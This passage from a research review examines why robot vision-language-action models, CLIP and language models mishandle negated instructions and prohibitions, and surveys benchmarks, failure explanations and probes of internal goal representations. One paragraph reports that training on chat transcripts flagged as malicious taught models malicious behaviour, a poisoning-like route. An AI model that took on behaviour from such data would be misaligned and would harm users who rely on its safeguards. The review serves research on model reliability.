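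An adapted robot could score well here by avoiding knives and steel bowls, so Li and colleagues also tested instructions that asked for those objects. The robot handed over the knife in 21 of 25 attempts, compared with 19 of 25 before NegaAlign, and put the steel bowl in the microwave in 23 of 25. Its behaviour therefore depended on the instruction and not just on the object. But the five negated instructions were again the ones used for adaptation, so these trials don't test negation of anything new. The knife instruction also remained the least reliable, with 13 failures in 50 trials.

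### Forbidden contact and other constraints

Other tests restrict how a robot may carry out a task. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping*, study instructions such as "grasp the mug, but never touch the handle". Their benchmark, NegGrasp, has 6,928 instructions for a simulated multi-fingered hand, including 2,793 in the test set. They chose forbidden parts that some of the original example grasps touched and others avoided, so each instruction rules out natural grasps but leaves at least one possible. A grasp breaks the prohibition if any point on the hand comes within 4 millimetres of the forbidden part.

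Two existing models, trained on data with almost no instructions about what to avoid, violated such instructions in 55.3% and 57.9% of cases. (These averages weight each combination of object type and forbidden part equally, because mugs make up most of the test.) Kim and colleagues then had a language model separate each instruction into a part to grasp and a part to avoid. A second program located the forbidden part on the object, and a geometric check picked the best of 16 candidate grasps. This cut violations to 36.2% and 29.9% without retraining either model.

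Their own grasp generator, with the same help, had a violation rate of 19.6%. It refines a random hand position in small steps, much like the diffusion planners described earlier, so a grasp can be steered while it is forming. At each step, the program compares the movements the generator would make for the permitted and forbidden parts, and uses the difference to push the fingers away from the forbidden part. This resembles dividing one probability distribution by another to get "A and not B". The program keeps only the sideways component of the push, to avoid cancelling the pull towards the permitted part, and applies it only if the fingers are heading close to the forbidden part. It also replaces bad candidates with copies of better ones twice along the way.

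Steering reduced violations from 19.6% to 17.2%, so most of the improvement over the older models came from the other changes. The language model removed "not" before the generator received the instruction, so the generator never had to interpret it. Grasps also had to be stable, and in a physics simulation only 38.7% of the final grasps were both stable and free of violations.

*STeP* (2026) gives results for whole tasks with added constraints on space, timing or both. SmolVLA, a small VLA, broke at least one constraint in 53% of runs and completed the task without a violation in only 14%. In the remaining third, it obeyed the constraints but didn't finish the task. A robot can therefore have a low violation rate because it often fails to complete tasks. The proposed system, which turns the constraints into temporal logic and plans movements to satisfy them, violated constraints in 20% of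 runs and completed the task without a violation in the other 80%.

A negated clause can lower a robot's success rate even if the robot could safely ignore the clause. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added clauses with "not" or "don't" about objects irrelevant to the task. Success fell from 46.5% to 22.2% for one version of π0 and from 27.7% to 14.2% for another VLA, Magma. A third, SpatialVLA, stayed at 22.9%, although its gripper approached the correct object less often.

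Negation may not account for all of this decline. Replacing an object's name with a description lowered the same π0's success by 16.7 percentage points, and changing the verb lowered it by 9. Negation lowered it more, by 24.3 points, but these models were evidently sensitive to any unfamiliar wording. The success of a version of π0 trained on paraphrased commands still fell from 55.2% to 33.0%.

### Telling a robot not to move

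A robot can obey most prohibitions by standing still, and this should be the easiest way to do it. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language-action models (VLAs) can stand still. They placed six trained models, including π0.5 and two versions of GR00T, in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks, and gave each model an empty instruction in 200 starting positions.

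When given no task, all six models started moving in every run, and five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. Jang and colleagues then began every instruction with "if no task is given do not move". All six still moved in every run without a task, and three completed even more unrequested tasks than before. The added sentence also reduced SmolVLA's success rate on real instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%. The researchers tried only one wording, so a different sentence might have worked better.

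Jang and colleagues also trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, neutral or a random string of letters. It then completed no tasks on these inputs, though in two of three training runs the arm often drifted by more than 5 centimetres. The training didn't help with commands the robot couldn't carry out. When an instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, the robot still completed some other task in 66–70% of runs, compared with 63.5% without the extra training.

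Written warnings work much better on vision-language models that plan in words. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gave such planners 6,069 instructions that they should decline or question, some of them contradictory, such as handing over a block without touching it. Gemini 2.5 Flash initially did best, declining or asking for clarification in 39.0% of cases. A Gemini model designed for robots did so in 16.5%, but better prompting raised this to 93.6%. A planner that declined everything would score 100%, however, so the rate needs to be read alongside performance on ordinary instructions.

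### Prohibitions that nobody states

People also expect a robot to respect prohibitions they never mention. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The instruction for the dangerous task contains no negation, so a robot that carries it out has understood the words without recognizing why it should refuse.

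Four vision-language-action models trained only on safe tasks also got better at the dangerous versions as they improved at the safe ones. π0 ended up completing 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. In 61% of the dangerous runs it reached the point where harm was imminent, so many of its failures were due to lack of skill rather than caution. On a real robot arm, with harmless substitutes for the hazards and 100 trials per instruction, π0 completed 46.0% of safe tasks and 39.6% of dangerous ones.

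Chen and colleagues then added examples of refusal, in which the robot begins the dangerous task but returns to its starting position before doing harm. Dangerous completions fell to 4% in simulation and 0.4% on the real arm, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs whose safe and dangerous versions looked and sounded alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The researchers also tried a separate vision-language model that could stop the robot. It caught every electrical and fire hazard in the test, but none of the threats to someone's property.

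## Why negation so often fails

The robots that picked up the excluded food and the agents that walked to the teddy they should have avoided had learned in quite different ways, so their mistakes may have different causes. Researchers usually attribute such failures to a shortage of negated examples, or to a tendency to go for whatever object the instruction names. The task itself also creates difficulties. "Not the knife" doesn't specify which object to choose, a single lapse violates a prohibition, and the formula for *not* can enlarge errors in learned values. These explanations predict different mistakes, and not all of them can explain scores below chance.

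### Too few negated examples

When people caption a photo, they rarely mention what is missing from it. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) report in *What "Not" to Detect* that negation words make up about 0.08% of the text in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, and 0.04% in the smaller Flickr30k. If a caption has about a dozen words, 0.08% is roughly one negation word per hundred captions. In books, over 28% of sentences contain a negation, according to a count cited in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026).

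*Tell Robot What Not to Do* attributes the robots' mistakes largely to the vision-language models behind them. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested such models on NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples drawn from photos, videos and chest X-rays. Most were versions of CLIP, which turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and scores the match by how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

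One NegBench task is to find a photo from a description such as "a beach with no people". The score is how often the right photo is among the top five results. Adding a negated statement to the captions of COCO, a standard photo collection, lowered the scores of three versions of CLIP by 6.8 to 7.7 percentage points. The other task is to pick the true caption for an image from four options, so guessing would score 25%. Most models scored close to that, and the best scored 39%.

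To find out whether more examples would help, Alhamoud and colleagues had a language model write negated captions for a collection of about 10 million images, then trained CLIP further on the results. They also trained a copy on the collection's ordinary captions. These are the scores on COCO:

| Further training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
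| Ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice exercises | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on ordinary captions raised the score on searches with negation by 6.5 points, and training on negated captions raised it by 9.8, so most of the improvement came from practice with captions of any kind. But the negated captions also reduced the gap between searches with and without negation from 6.8 points to 0.7, and they raised the multiple-choice score, which ordinary captions lowered. The scarcity of negation in training data is therefore a cause of the failures. Hill and colleagues' agent also fits this explanation, since it improved from 40% to 78% as its training covered more negated words.

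It's unlikely to be the only cause. In the last row of the table, CLIP was trained on about 70 million captions, including exercises in the same format as the test, and still chose wrongly nearly half the time. Some examples of negation also teach very little. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examined eight popular collections of language tasks and found that a system could often ignore the negations and still answer correctly. *From No to Know* (2025) likewise warns that adding negated examples may not help, because models often learn superficial cues from them.

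ConCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on negated captions that all followed one template. It learned to give nearly the same embedding to every negated caption, whichever object the caption named, so it could distinguish "a cat" from "no cat" but not "no cat" from "no dog". Its overall score on NegBench was no better than that of the original CLIP.

### The pull of the named thing

CLIP learns by matching a batch of images to their captions. If one caption is "a beach with no people" and the other images show kitchens and dogs, the word "beach" is enough to find the right image, so training does not reward CLIP for using the rest of the caption. "No people" would matter only if the batch also contained a crowded beach. More captions of the same kind would not change this, which supports the argument in *Bi-MCQ* (2026) that the problem lies partly in how these models compare images with text,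 not only in a lack of data.

A model trained this way should favour any caption that mentions what is in the picture, even one that denies it. Alhamoud and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP. On one set of photos, it answered 82% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the right caption was affirmative, but only 3% when the right caption was negated. Random guessing would have scored 25%. Given a photo of a cat, CLIP tended to prefer "this image does not include a cat" to a true caption saying that some other object was absent.

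Aggarwal, More and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What's Not There*, measured the pull more directly. They used small photos from ten classes, such as trucks, and ten captions of the form "This image depicts a truck". CLIP picked the caption with the right class 89.5% of the time. When they changed all ten captions to "does not depict", CLIP picked the one that named the object in the photo, and was therefore false, 89.8% of the time. The negation had made almost no difference. (Aggarwal and colleagues treat a score near 10%, the rate for random choice, as a sign of good understanding. But a model that understood the captions would never pick the only false one, so it would score 0%.)

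The same pull affects searches. In *Negation Matters*, Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar (2026) used CLIP to search for "an image of a dog not on a beach", and the top five results all showed beaches.

Negation may fail because the embedding of "no cat" contains too much "cat", and removing some of it does help. Aggarwal and colleagues use a program to find the negated phrase in a caption. They subtract the part of the caption's embedding that points in the direction of that phrase, then correct for a bias that all of the model's embeddings share. This raised CLIP's multiple-choice score on NegBench from 25.5% to 67.0% without any training. A model already trained on millions of negated captions scored 54.0% without the correction and 66.2% with it. However, the method relies on the program to handle the word "not", and the program struggles with phrases such as "a large, decorative, but clearly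 not present, table".

Kang and colleagues found that models that draw a box around whatever fits a description, such as "person without skateboard", pay little attention to negation words, partly because they process "not" and the word it modifies as separate units. Their remedy merges the two into one unit in which "not" has double weight, and adds training on 91,110 captions rich in negation. For the detector Grounding DINO, the average score on descriptions of something absent rose from 22.5 to 29.7 out of 100. But the score on descriptions of something present also rose, from 20.1 to 26.4, so much of the gain had little to do with negation. Scores also rose by up to 10.8 points on a stricter test, which penalises a model for drawing the same box for "black dog" and "dog that is not black". This is better evidence that the remedy helps with negation.

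Revising the words alone is not enough to make a robot follow negated instructions reliably. When Li and colleagues removed the part of NegaAlign that trains the image representations and kept the part that revises the words, π0.5's success on negated instructions fell from 88.45% to 21.35%. In their tests, a robot model trained with APT, a method designed to preserve the knowledge of the underlying vision-language model, succeeded on 75.46% of affirmative commands but only 8.20% of negated ones.

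### Inside language models

Early language models also handled negation poorly, even though they trained on text full of it and scarcity should have mattered less. *What BERT is not* (2019), by Allyson Ettinger, tested the language model BERT on sentences such as "A robin is not a …", and *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* summarises the result by saying that BERT mostly disregarded negation. The sentences came from a 1983 study of people, whose immediate brain responses also treated "bird" as the more natural ending. A system can therefore understand negation and still be drawn to the named thing at first, as long as a later step overrides that pull.

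Making models larger did not reliably fix their trouble with negation. Joel Jang, Seonghyeon Ye and Minjoon Seo were among the first to report, in 2022, that language models did worse when a prompt contained a negation, and that larger models could do even worse. Truong and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023, and only training models to follow instructions reduced it. Zhang, Su and colleagues found in *NegVQA* (2025) that as models that answer questions about pictures got larger, their accuracy on negated questions first fell and then rose.

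Recent commercial models still often give the same answer after a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" or another negation into questions that a model could answer, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Open models ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 27B to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. Models repeated their original answers more often when they had been more confident in them.

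These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model may treat the "not" as a typo. "Name any city except Madrid" would test exclusion more fairly. Neither commercial model is the strongest its developer offers, so newer ones may do better.

Two studies examined the internals of open models to find the cause. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong ending, such as "mammal" and "frog". Six models gave the right ending the higher probability for only 45–58% of negated prompts, compared with 92–97% of the affirmative versions. But adding the negation made the right ending more likely relative to the wrong one in 95–98% of cases, so the models almost always responded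 to "not", though often too weakly to change the answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced the computation in two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral:

1. Early layers copy information about "not" to the position of the word it negates.
2. Middle layers build a representation of the whole negated phrase. "Not gas", for example, makes "solid" more likely. The researchers found signs of this in over 80% of examples, and signs that the model suppresses the negated idea itself in over 30%.
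3. Some later attention layers then promote words that often occur near the negated word, such as "frog" after "amphibian".

Disabling attention from a suitable layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. (They report the best result over all possible layers, which flatters the method a little.)

Yoon and colleagues give a different account, based mainly on Gemma 3 12B. When "not" appears, the parts of the network that look up "Madrid" become less active, while others keep the answer within the right category, such as cities. A third group promotes one particular member of that category, such as Paris, regardless of which answer the question excludes. The model therefore fails if the suppression is too weak or if the promoted answer happens to be the excluded one. The two studies used different prompts and may both be right.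 In both, the network responds correctly to "not", but stronger signals can override that response.

Ordinary training on negated examples can make a model worse at avoiding its favourite answer when that answer is excluded. Gemma changed its answer in 97% of cases on questions like those it had trained on, but it had learned a stock reply for each category, which made up about 92% of its answers there. When the excluded answer was its favourite, it changed its answer in 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2% before training. Yoon and colleagues did better by training the model to exaggerate its own response to "not", and to do so more strongly when it was confident in the original answer. They trained it only on factual questions, but on five other sets of questions, some about pictures, it changed its answer in 85.0% of cases, up from 46.9%. The training supplied no correct answers, so the model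 must already have had most of what it needed to respond to "not".

Learning from text that contains negation is a separate problem. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents that described a claim and flagged it as false. Every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, came to treat the claim as true. Chat transcripts flagged as malicious could also teach models to behave maliciously. Mayne and colleagues found that a model can learn a version that includes the negation, but that further training tends to undo it. León's ResNet also stopped handling *not* correctly when it was trained for too long. Neither result suggests that more data of the same kind would be enough.

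### A target that the instruction leaves open

Unlike "hand me the spoon", the request "hand me something other than the knife" doesn't specify what to fetch unless the listener knows what else is in the drawer. The favourites that Yoon and colleagues found look like one way of handling this. When the network has to produce a city other than Madrid, it uses a default.

CLIP represents a caption as a single direction and ranks images by how close they are to it. Images that show a dog lie fairly close together, but images that don't show one include beaches, kitchens and X-rays, and no single direction is close to all of them. *SpaceVLM* therefore treats "A but not N" as a region instead of a point. It draws one circle around the embedding of A and another around that of N, then ranks images by how close they are to the middle of the area inside the first circle and outside the second. The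 method relies on A to narrow the search. It needs no extra training and improves results by about 30% on average over earlier methods.

An open target can't explain the worst failures, however. Hill and colleagues' room contained only two objects, so "not a teddy" left exactly one correct choice, yet the agent went to the teddy more than half the time. NegBench's multiple-choice questions list all four options, and CLIP scored 3% on the negated ones. If openness were the main problem, listing the alternatives should have solved it. An open target should instead lead to hesitation or an arbitrary choice among permitted options. The target can also stay open after any amount of training, because an instruction such as "any tool except the knife" may not contain enough information to show which tool the person would like.

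### One lapse is enough

Prohibitions are hard to obey, even for an agent that understands them, because each extra step is another chance to break them, just as it is another chance to reach a goal. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of touching a vase at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, the chance that it touches the vase at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same behaviour therefore achieves "eventually touch the vase" 63% of the time but obeys "never touch the vase" only 37% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the agent almost always touches the vase, which achieves the goal and breaks the prohibition.

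Negating an "eventually" goal is hard because it produces an "always" goal, in which the agent must avoid something at every step and a single mistake means failure. "Always hold the cup" contains no negation, but an agent with a 1% chance of dropping the cup at each step fails as often as one with a 1% chance per step of doing something it was told never to do. Negating "always hold the cup" gives "at some point, don't hold the cup", which is very easy because the agent needs to succeed only once.

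More data can lower the risk at each step, but any risk that remains will show up in a long enough run. This explanation fits the agents that broke prohibitions more often in longer runs. It does not cover exclusion goals or questions with a single answer, and it does not explain why some language models approve of a forbidden action when asked about it only once. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports Elkins and Chun's (2026) finding that open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

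### Errors in composed values

The formula for *not* in the Boolean task algebra can triple the error in learned values, but only if the errors in its three terms all shift the result in the same direction. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the result's typical error is √3, or about 1.7, times that of a single term. If all three values are too high by the same amount, the result is too high by that amount.

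This can explain why long formulas with many negations did worse in grids where moves often went wrong, but not the failures in CLIP, language models or robot models, which don't use the formula. It also doesn't explain why an agent would prefer the forbidden object in particular, since the errors could favour any object.

The table compares the explanations:

| Explanation | Predicts scores below chance? | Predicts improvement with more negated words? | Would survive unlimited data? |
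|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce examples | Only if the named thing also attracts the system | Yes | No |
| Pull of the named thing | Yes | Only if training rewards excluding it | Yes, if training never rewards excluding it |
| Open target | No | Slightly, as the system learns the usual alternatives | Yes, if the instruction leaves out what is needed |
| One lapse | No | No | Yes, unless the risk at each step falls to zero |
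| Errors in values | No | No, though better-learned values help | No, if the values become exact |

Scarcity and pull explain negation's failures best together. We need both to explain Hill and colleagues' results, since pull accounts for the below-chance score and scarcity accounts for the improvement with more words.

### Whether "not" is always the hardest operator

Negation is hard only in some settings, so the difficulty is not inherent to it. In the Boolean task algebra, negation is as exact as *and* and *or*, and applying it twice returns the original learned value, including any error. With ordinary value functions, *or* has an exact formula under the right conditions, but *and* can't have one. After training on 20 objects, León's ResNet followed negated instructions about new objects but failed the same test with *or*.

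The wording matters too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that language models' accuracy changed greatly when the same content was negated with a prefix such as "un-" instead of the word "not", so the logical operation alone can't have caused the difference.

*Not* probably looks hardest because a common shortcut handles it worst. A system that ignores the logical words and goes to any object the instruction names will always satisfy "a box or a ball". It will sometimes satisfy "blue and square", if the first blue object it finds is also square. It will fail at "not a box" because it will go to the box.

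## Whether correct composition shows an internal goal algebra

An agent that goes to the box after being told "not a box" has failed to apply *not*. Success is harder to interpret, because very different mechanisms can lead an agent to the right object for a new formula. One is an internal goal algebra, in which *and*, *or* and *not* operate on the agent's own representations of goals.

### What the claim requires

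Let h(g) stand for the agent's internal representation of a goal g, such as the activity in some part of its network after it receives the instruction. The agent has an internal goal algebra if there is a single operation N for which

N(h(g)) = h(¬g), for every goal g,

if *and* and *or* have similar operations that take two representations, and if the representations control what the agent does. Control means that writing h(g) into the agent makes it pursue g, whatever its instruction was. In a trained network, the equation could hold only approximately.

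The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, because a table that pairs each goal with its negation satisfies it for any finite list of goals with different representations. N should therefore count only if researchers can find it using some goals and then apply it successfully to others. A stored copy of the instruction would also satisfy the equation, with "put 'not' in front" as N. The laws of logic exclude this case, since applying N twice should return the original representation, but "not not blue" is a longer string than "blue". In Abel and Ho's terms, the copy records a goal's syntax, but an algebra has to work on its semantics.

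The requirement of control also comes from Abel and Ho's account of goals. They distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational.

The Boolean task algebra meets the whole definition if the code that combines the values counts as part of the agent. It represents a goal as an extended value function, and the negation operation N subtracts that function from the sum of the functions for the universal and empty goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues wrote this algebra themselves, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. It is much less clear whether a network can acquire such an algebra through training.

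### Inferring structure from behaviour

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the systematicity of human thought by arguing that thoughts have a structure in which the same parts can appear in different places. By the same reasoning, an agent that can fetch a blue object that is not square should also be able to fetch a square object that is not blue. If it can, the natural explanation is that it has reusable representations of "blue", "square" and "not".

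The best argument for this inference is that formulas can be of any length, but an agent can store only a limited number of answers. If it succeeds on a large random sample of formulas it has never practised, it can't be retrieving a stored answer for each one. As a small example, StructLTL succeeded with conjunctions of three propositions after training on conjunctions of two.

Psychologists already infer goals from animals' behaviour. Abel and Ho describe tests in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat needs little training to stop running to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal rather than just repeating a habit.

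*General agents contain world models* (2025) argues mathematically that an agent must have learned a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of composite goals, which are sequences of sub-goals in temporal logic. The paper defines an agent as a map from situations and goals to actions, so its conclusion holds however the agent represents those goals. The argument lets us infer from behaviour what an agent knows about the world, but not what form its goals take.

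The counting argument is incomplete because many formulas mean the same thing. In the four-object room, infinitely many formulas describe only 16 goal sets, and the agent can fetch only four objects. Something must work out which set a new formula describes, but the agent itself may need only four routes. Success on new formulas therefore rules out a lookup table of formulas, but the mechanism could still be combining something other than the agent's goals.

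### Four other explanations

There are at least four such mechanisms, and each would produce the same behaviour as an internal goal algebra:

| Mechanism | What happens with "a blue object that is not a square" |
|---|---|
| Designer's code | A program outside the network intersects the goal sets for "blue" and "not square" and makes the blue circle the agent's target |
| Lookup | The agent marks the blue circle 1 and the other three objects 0 on its list, then follows its stored route to the blue circle |
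| Object check | The network tests each object in view for being blue and for being square, then heads for the one that passes |
| Rewriting | A language model or part of the network turns the instruction into a familiar command, "fetch the blue circle" |
| Internal goal algebra | The network turns its representation of "square" into one of "not square", combines it with "blue" and pursues the result |

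All five mechanisms fetch the blue circle. They would also pass a test with deceptive instructions, which would reveal an agent that just grabs the nearest object.

Code outside a network can greatly change how a system handles negation without changing the network. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) gave Octo, an open-source VLA, 800 commands that prohibited an action. In 70.2% of cases, Octo produced nearly the same movement as it did for the command without the prohibition. They then added a program that has a vision-language model fill in a form listing the target and any blocked actions, and uses the form to decide whether to allow the movement. This program withheld the movement in all 800 cases, whereas asking the vision-language model for a direct yes or no had worked in only 36.5%. Someone who observed only the complete system might conclude that the robot understood prohibitions,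 even though Octo had not changed.

A lookup is possible because every task in the Boolean task algebra reduces to a set of goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof use ordinary code for the lookup, but a network could learn to do it. Hill and colleagues note that Rumelhart and colleagues trained a two-layer network to negate patterns of 0s and 1s in 1986. Negating a list of 0s and 1s, one for each object, would turn "square" into "not square". If that list controlled the agent, the result would be close to an internal goal algebra, though one limited to a fixed list of objects.

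Checking objects one at a time requires even less. Let b(x) be 1 if object x is blue and 0 if it isn't, and define s(x) the same way for "square". The score b(x) · (1 − s(x)) is 1 for the blue circle and 0 for the other three objects. A network that computes this score uses *and* and *not* correctly, but it applies them to its classifications of each object. It may have no representation of "blue and not square" until an object comes into view.

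In one robot system, Qwen rewrote "the drink that is not red" as "the green drink" before π0.5 received the command. Both phrases have the same goal set in that scene, so the robot's success is not evidence of how π0.5 would represent "not red".

### Tests that separate them

Some tests of behaviour can rule out particular mechanisms:

| Test | Example | What a pass counts against |
|---|---|---|
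| New argument for a known operator | "Not a teddy", after practice with "not a box" | A memorised name for each negation |
| New kind of permitted object | A blue star that the agent has never fetched | Lookup, and rewriting if no familiar command mentions stars |
| Double negation | ¬¬blue | A *not* that changes every goal in the same direction |
| De Morgan's laws and other equivalent wordings | ¬(blue ∨ square) and ¬blue ∧ ¬square | Separate responses to different forms of words |
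| No permitted object | "Blue and not square" when only squares are in view | Rewriting that always names something in view |

None of these behavioural tests can rule out that correct composition comes from code the designers wrote, since a program could pass them all. But the designers don't need behavioural tests to check this, because they know what code they put in.

Double negation restricts the form that N can take. Suppose a network handles "not" by adding a fixed vector v to the representation of any goal. Doing this twice gives h(g) + 2v, which equals h(g) only if v is zero, and then "not" has no effect. Subtracting from a constant works, because c − (c − h(g)) = h(g), and the Boolean task algebra uses this form. An agent could therefore follow "not" with every new object and still lack the *not* of a logical algebra. (Later layers might learn to treat 2v as no negation at all,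 so researchers would need to check both the representation and the behaviour.)

When two formulas are equivalent, an agent's mistakes are more informative than its successes, because it might learn ¬(blue ∨ square) and ¬blue ∧ ¬square separately and do well on both. If it has one representation for the two, it should also fail on them in the same scenes. However, StructLTL could show the same agreement because its program would reduce both formulas to the same short one before passing it to the network.

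A scene with no permitted object is a useful test of rewriting. Qwen would have no correct object to name and might drop the exclusion, as it did when it wrote "place any food on the plate". An agent that represents the goal could look in the next room and recognise a blue circle if it found one. An object checker that kept exploring could do the same, so this test does not distinguish between those two.

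Failing the test is weak evidence that an agent lacks an internal goal algebra. The agent that uses the Boolean task algebra would pick up the nearest square, because that is the quickest way to end the run, even though its algebra is exact. Robot models also often carry out some other task when the object they are told to fetch is absent, even if the instruction contains no negation.

Interventions on internal representations could separate all the mechanisms. To test for a general *not*, researchers would:

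1. record the network's activity for some goals and their negations, such as "box" and "not box";
2. find one operation that turns each goal's activity into that of its negation;
3. apply the operation to the activity for a goal they had left out, such as "teddy", and write the result back into the network;
4. check whether the agent now goes to the other object, in rooms with various alternatives, and whether applying the operation again sends it back to the teddy.

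A similar experiment could detect rewriting inside the network. Researchers would record the activity for "not red" in a scene with a red drink and a green one, then copy it into a scene with a red drink and a yellow one. If the activity represents "not red", the robot should take the yellow drink. If it represents "green", the robot will have no target. To detect an object checker, they could look for a representation of "not square" before any object is in view.

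### Where robot models keep their goals

Researchers have done experiments of this kind with simple goals. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses *activation patching* to study three VLAs: π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. Activation patching means running a model on two slightly different inputs, copying part of its internal activity from one run to the other, and measuring how much its planned movement changes.

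In one kind of comparison, the robot is told to pick up an apple on its left, with a banana on its right. In a second run, the objects are swapped and the robot is told to pick up the banana, now on the left. Copying the early activity at the word "banana" from the second run into the first can send the arm right, towards the banana. If the copied activity had represented a location, the arm would still have gone left. These models therefore have a representation of "banana" that works in a different scene and controls which object the robot reaches for. An internal goal algebra would need representations like this for its simplest goals.

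Deeper in the network, the copied activity encodes a location. The part of the model that generates movements gets most of its information from one to three neighbouring layers. In the example above, where both targets are on the left, copying everything those layers supply moved the planned path at most 2.2% of the way to the path for the other object. When the two targets were in different places, copying three layers moved it about 70% of the way in MolmoBot and π0.5 and over 40% in MolmoAct2.

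This restricts where negation could take effect. With only an apple and a banana in view, "the banana" and "not the apple" lead to the same location. A movement generator that receives only that location can't distinguish the two instructions, so any operation on goals must happen earlier. But these experiments used only affirmative commands for single objects, so they provide evidence of separate goals but not of operations on them. They also covered only the first moment of each run, in 26 scenes with two objects each.

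*Tell Robot What Not to Do* traces how words affect movements in π0.5 by blocking parts of the path between them. The researchers compared the model's planned actions for a permitted command and an excluded one, such as picking up the green drink and picking up the red one. Blocking the path from the text to the image representations removed nearly all of the difference between the two, while blocking the movement generator's direct access to the text in the deeper layers removed almost none. In π0.5, the words therefore affect the movement mainly by changing how the model represents the image.

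This agrees with the patching results, which also found the target's location in π0.5's image representations. But the route depends on the model's design. In MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, the image representations have no access to the instruction, so information about the target must take another route. The blocking experiment also compared two affirmative commands, so it shows how a chosen goal reaches the arm, but the model might choose between "red" and "not red" anywhere before that.

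Li and colleagues did study negated instructions when they removed or moved parts of NegaAlign. These are π0.5's success rates:

| Version of NegaAlign | Affirmative commands | Negated commands |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the middle layers | 92.51% | 88.45% |
| Without image alignment | 91.27% | 21.35% |
| Ungated layers | 40.52% | 86.65% |
| In shallow layers | 92.26% | 85.10% |
| In deep layers | 91.92% | 62.20% |

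The low score on negated commands without image alignment fits the blocking experiment. With ungated layers, the model revised every instruction, even those without a negation. It still followed negated commands but failed most affirmative ones. NegaAlign therefore needs a separate signal for whether a command is negated, much as N should apply only where a formula contains *not*. But Li and colleagues built this signal into the new layers and trained it with labels, so its success doesn't show that π0.5 had already learned to separate negation from content.

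The layers also learn something closer to rewriting than to negation. Their training moves the content of a negated instruction towards that of a permitted affirmative command. For "any food except the chips", the target each time is randomly either the command for fries or the one for hamburger, so the content that best matches both on average lies somewhere between them. This is an average of two goals, whereas the complement of "chips" is a set that contains both.

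### Goals that researchers can read but the agent may not use

A representation can contain a goal without controlling the agent. Researchers often study what a network represents by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads some fact from the network's activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to recover an agent's goal location and its plans for several steps ahead. But a probe can succeed even if the rest of the network ignores the information.

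Jin and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in OpenVLA, another open-source VLA. They kept the scene fixed and changed only the instruction. When the instructions described targets by their position relative to another object, a probe detected the new target in every case, but the robot's first movement changed noticeably in only 7.7% of cases. The movement changed noticeably in 7.0% of the 600 cases with combined descriptions, such as an attribute and a spatial relation.

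Even these low figures overstate the response. Jin and colleagues counted a movement as changed if the change was larger than 95% of those caused by rewording the same goal. About 5% of rewordings would therefore also count, so OpenVLA responded to a new goal hardly more often than to a rewording of the old one. They also tried activation patching, which had little effect, and say that their probes do not show whether the model uses the information they detect. OpenVLA is an early model, and Octo's movements changed in 37.5% of cases in the same relative-position test, so the gap varies between models.

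*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that 20 of the 1,024 numbers in a layer of one VLA were enough to identify the robot's task. When the researchers replaced these with the numbers from a different task, the robot still completed its original task every time for three pairs of tasks, and 67% of the time for a fourth. If the 20 numbers had determined the goal, the robot should have switched tasks. The researchers conclude that the goal and the movement have separate representations, but they do not claim that these numbers control which goal the robot pursues.

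Other experiments change behaviour by removing a goal rather than negating it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese. The researchers took the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted this "cheese vector" while the agent was moving. The agent then ignored the cheese, which is different from avoiding it or looking for something else. The vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position, whereas a representation of "cheese" as a goal should work wherever the cheese is.

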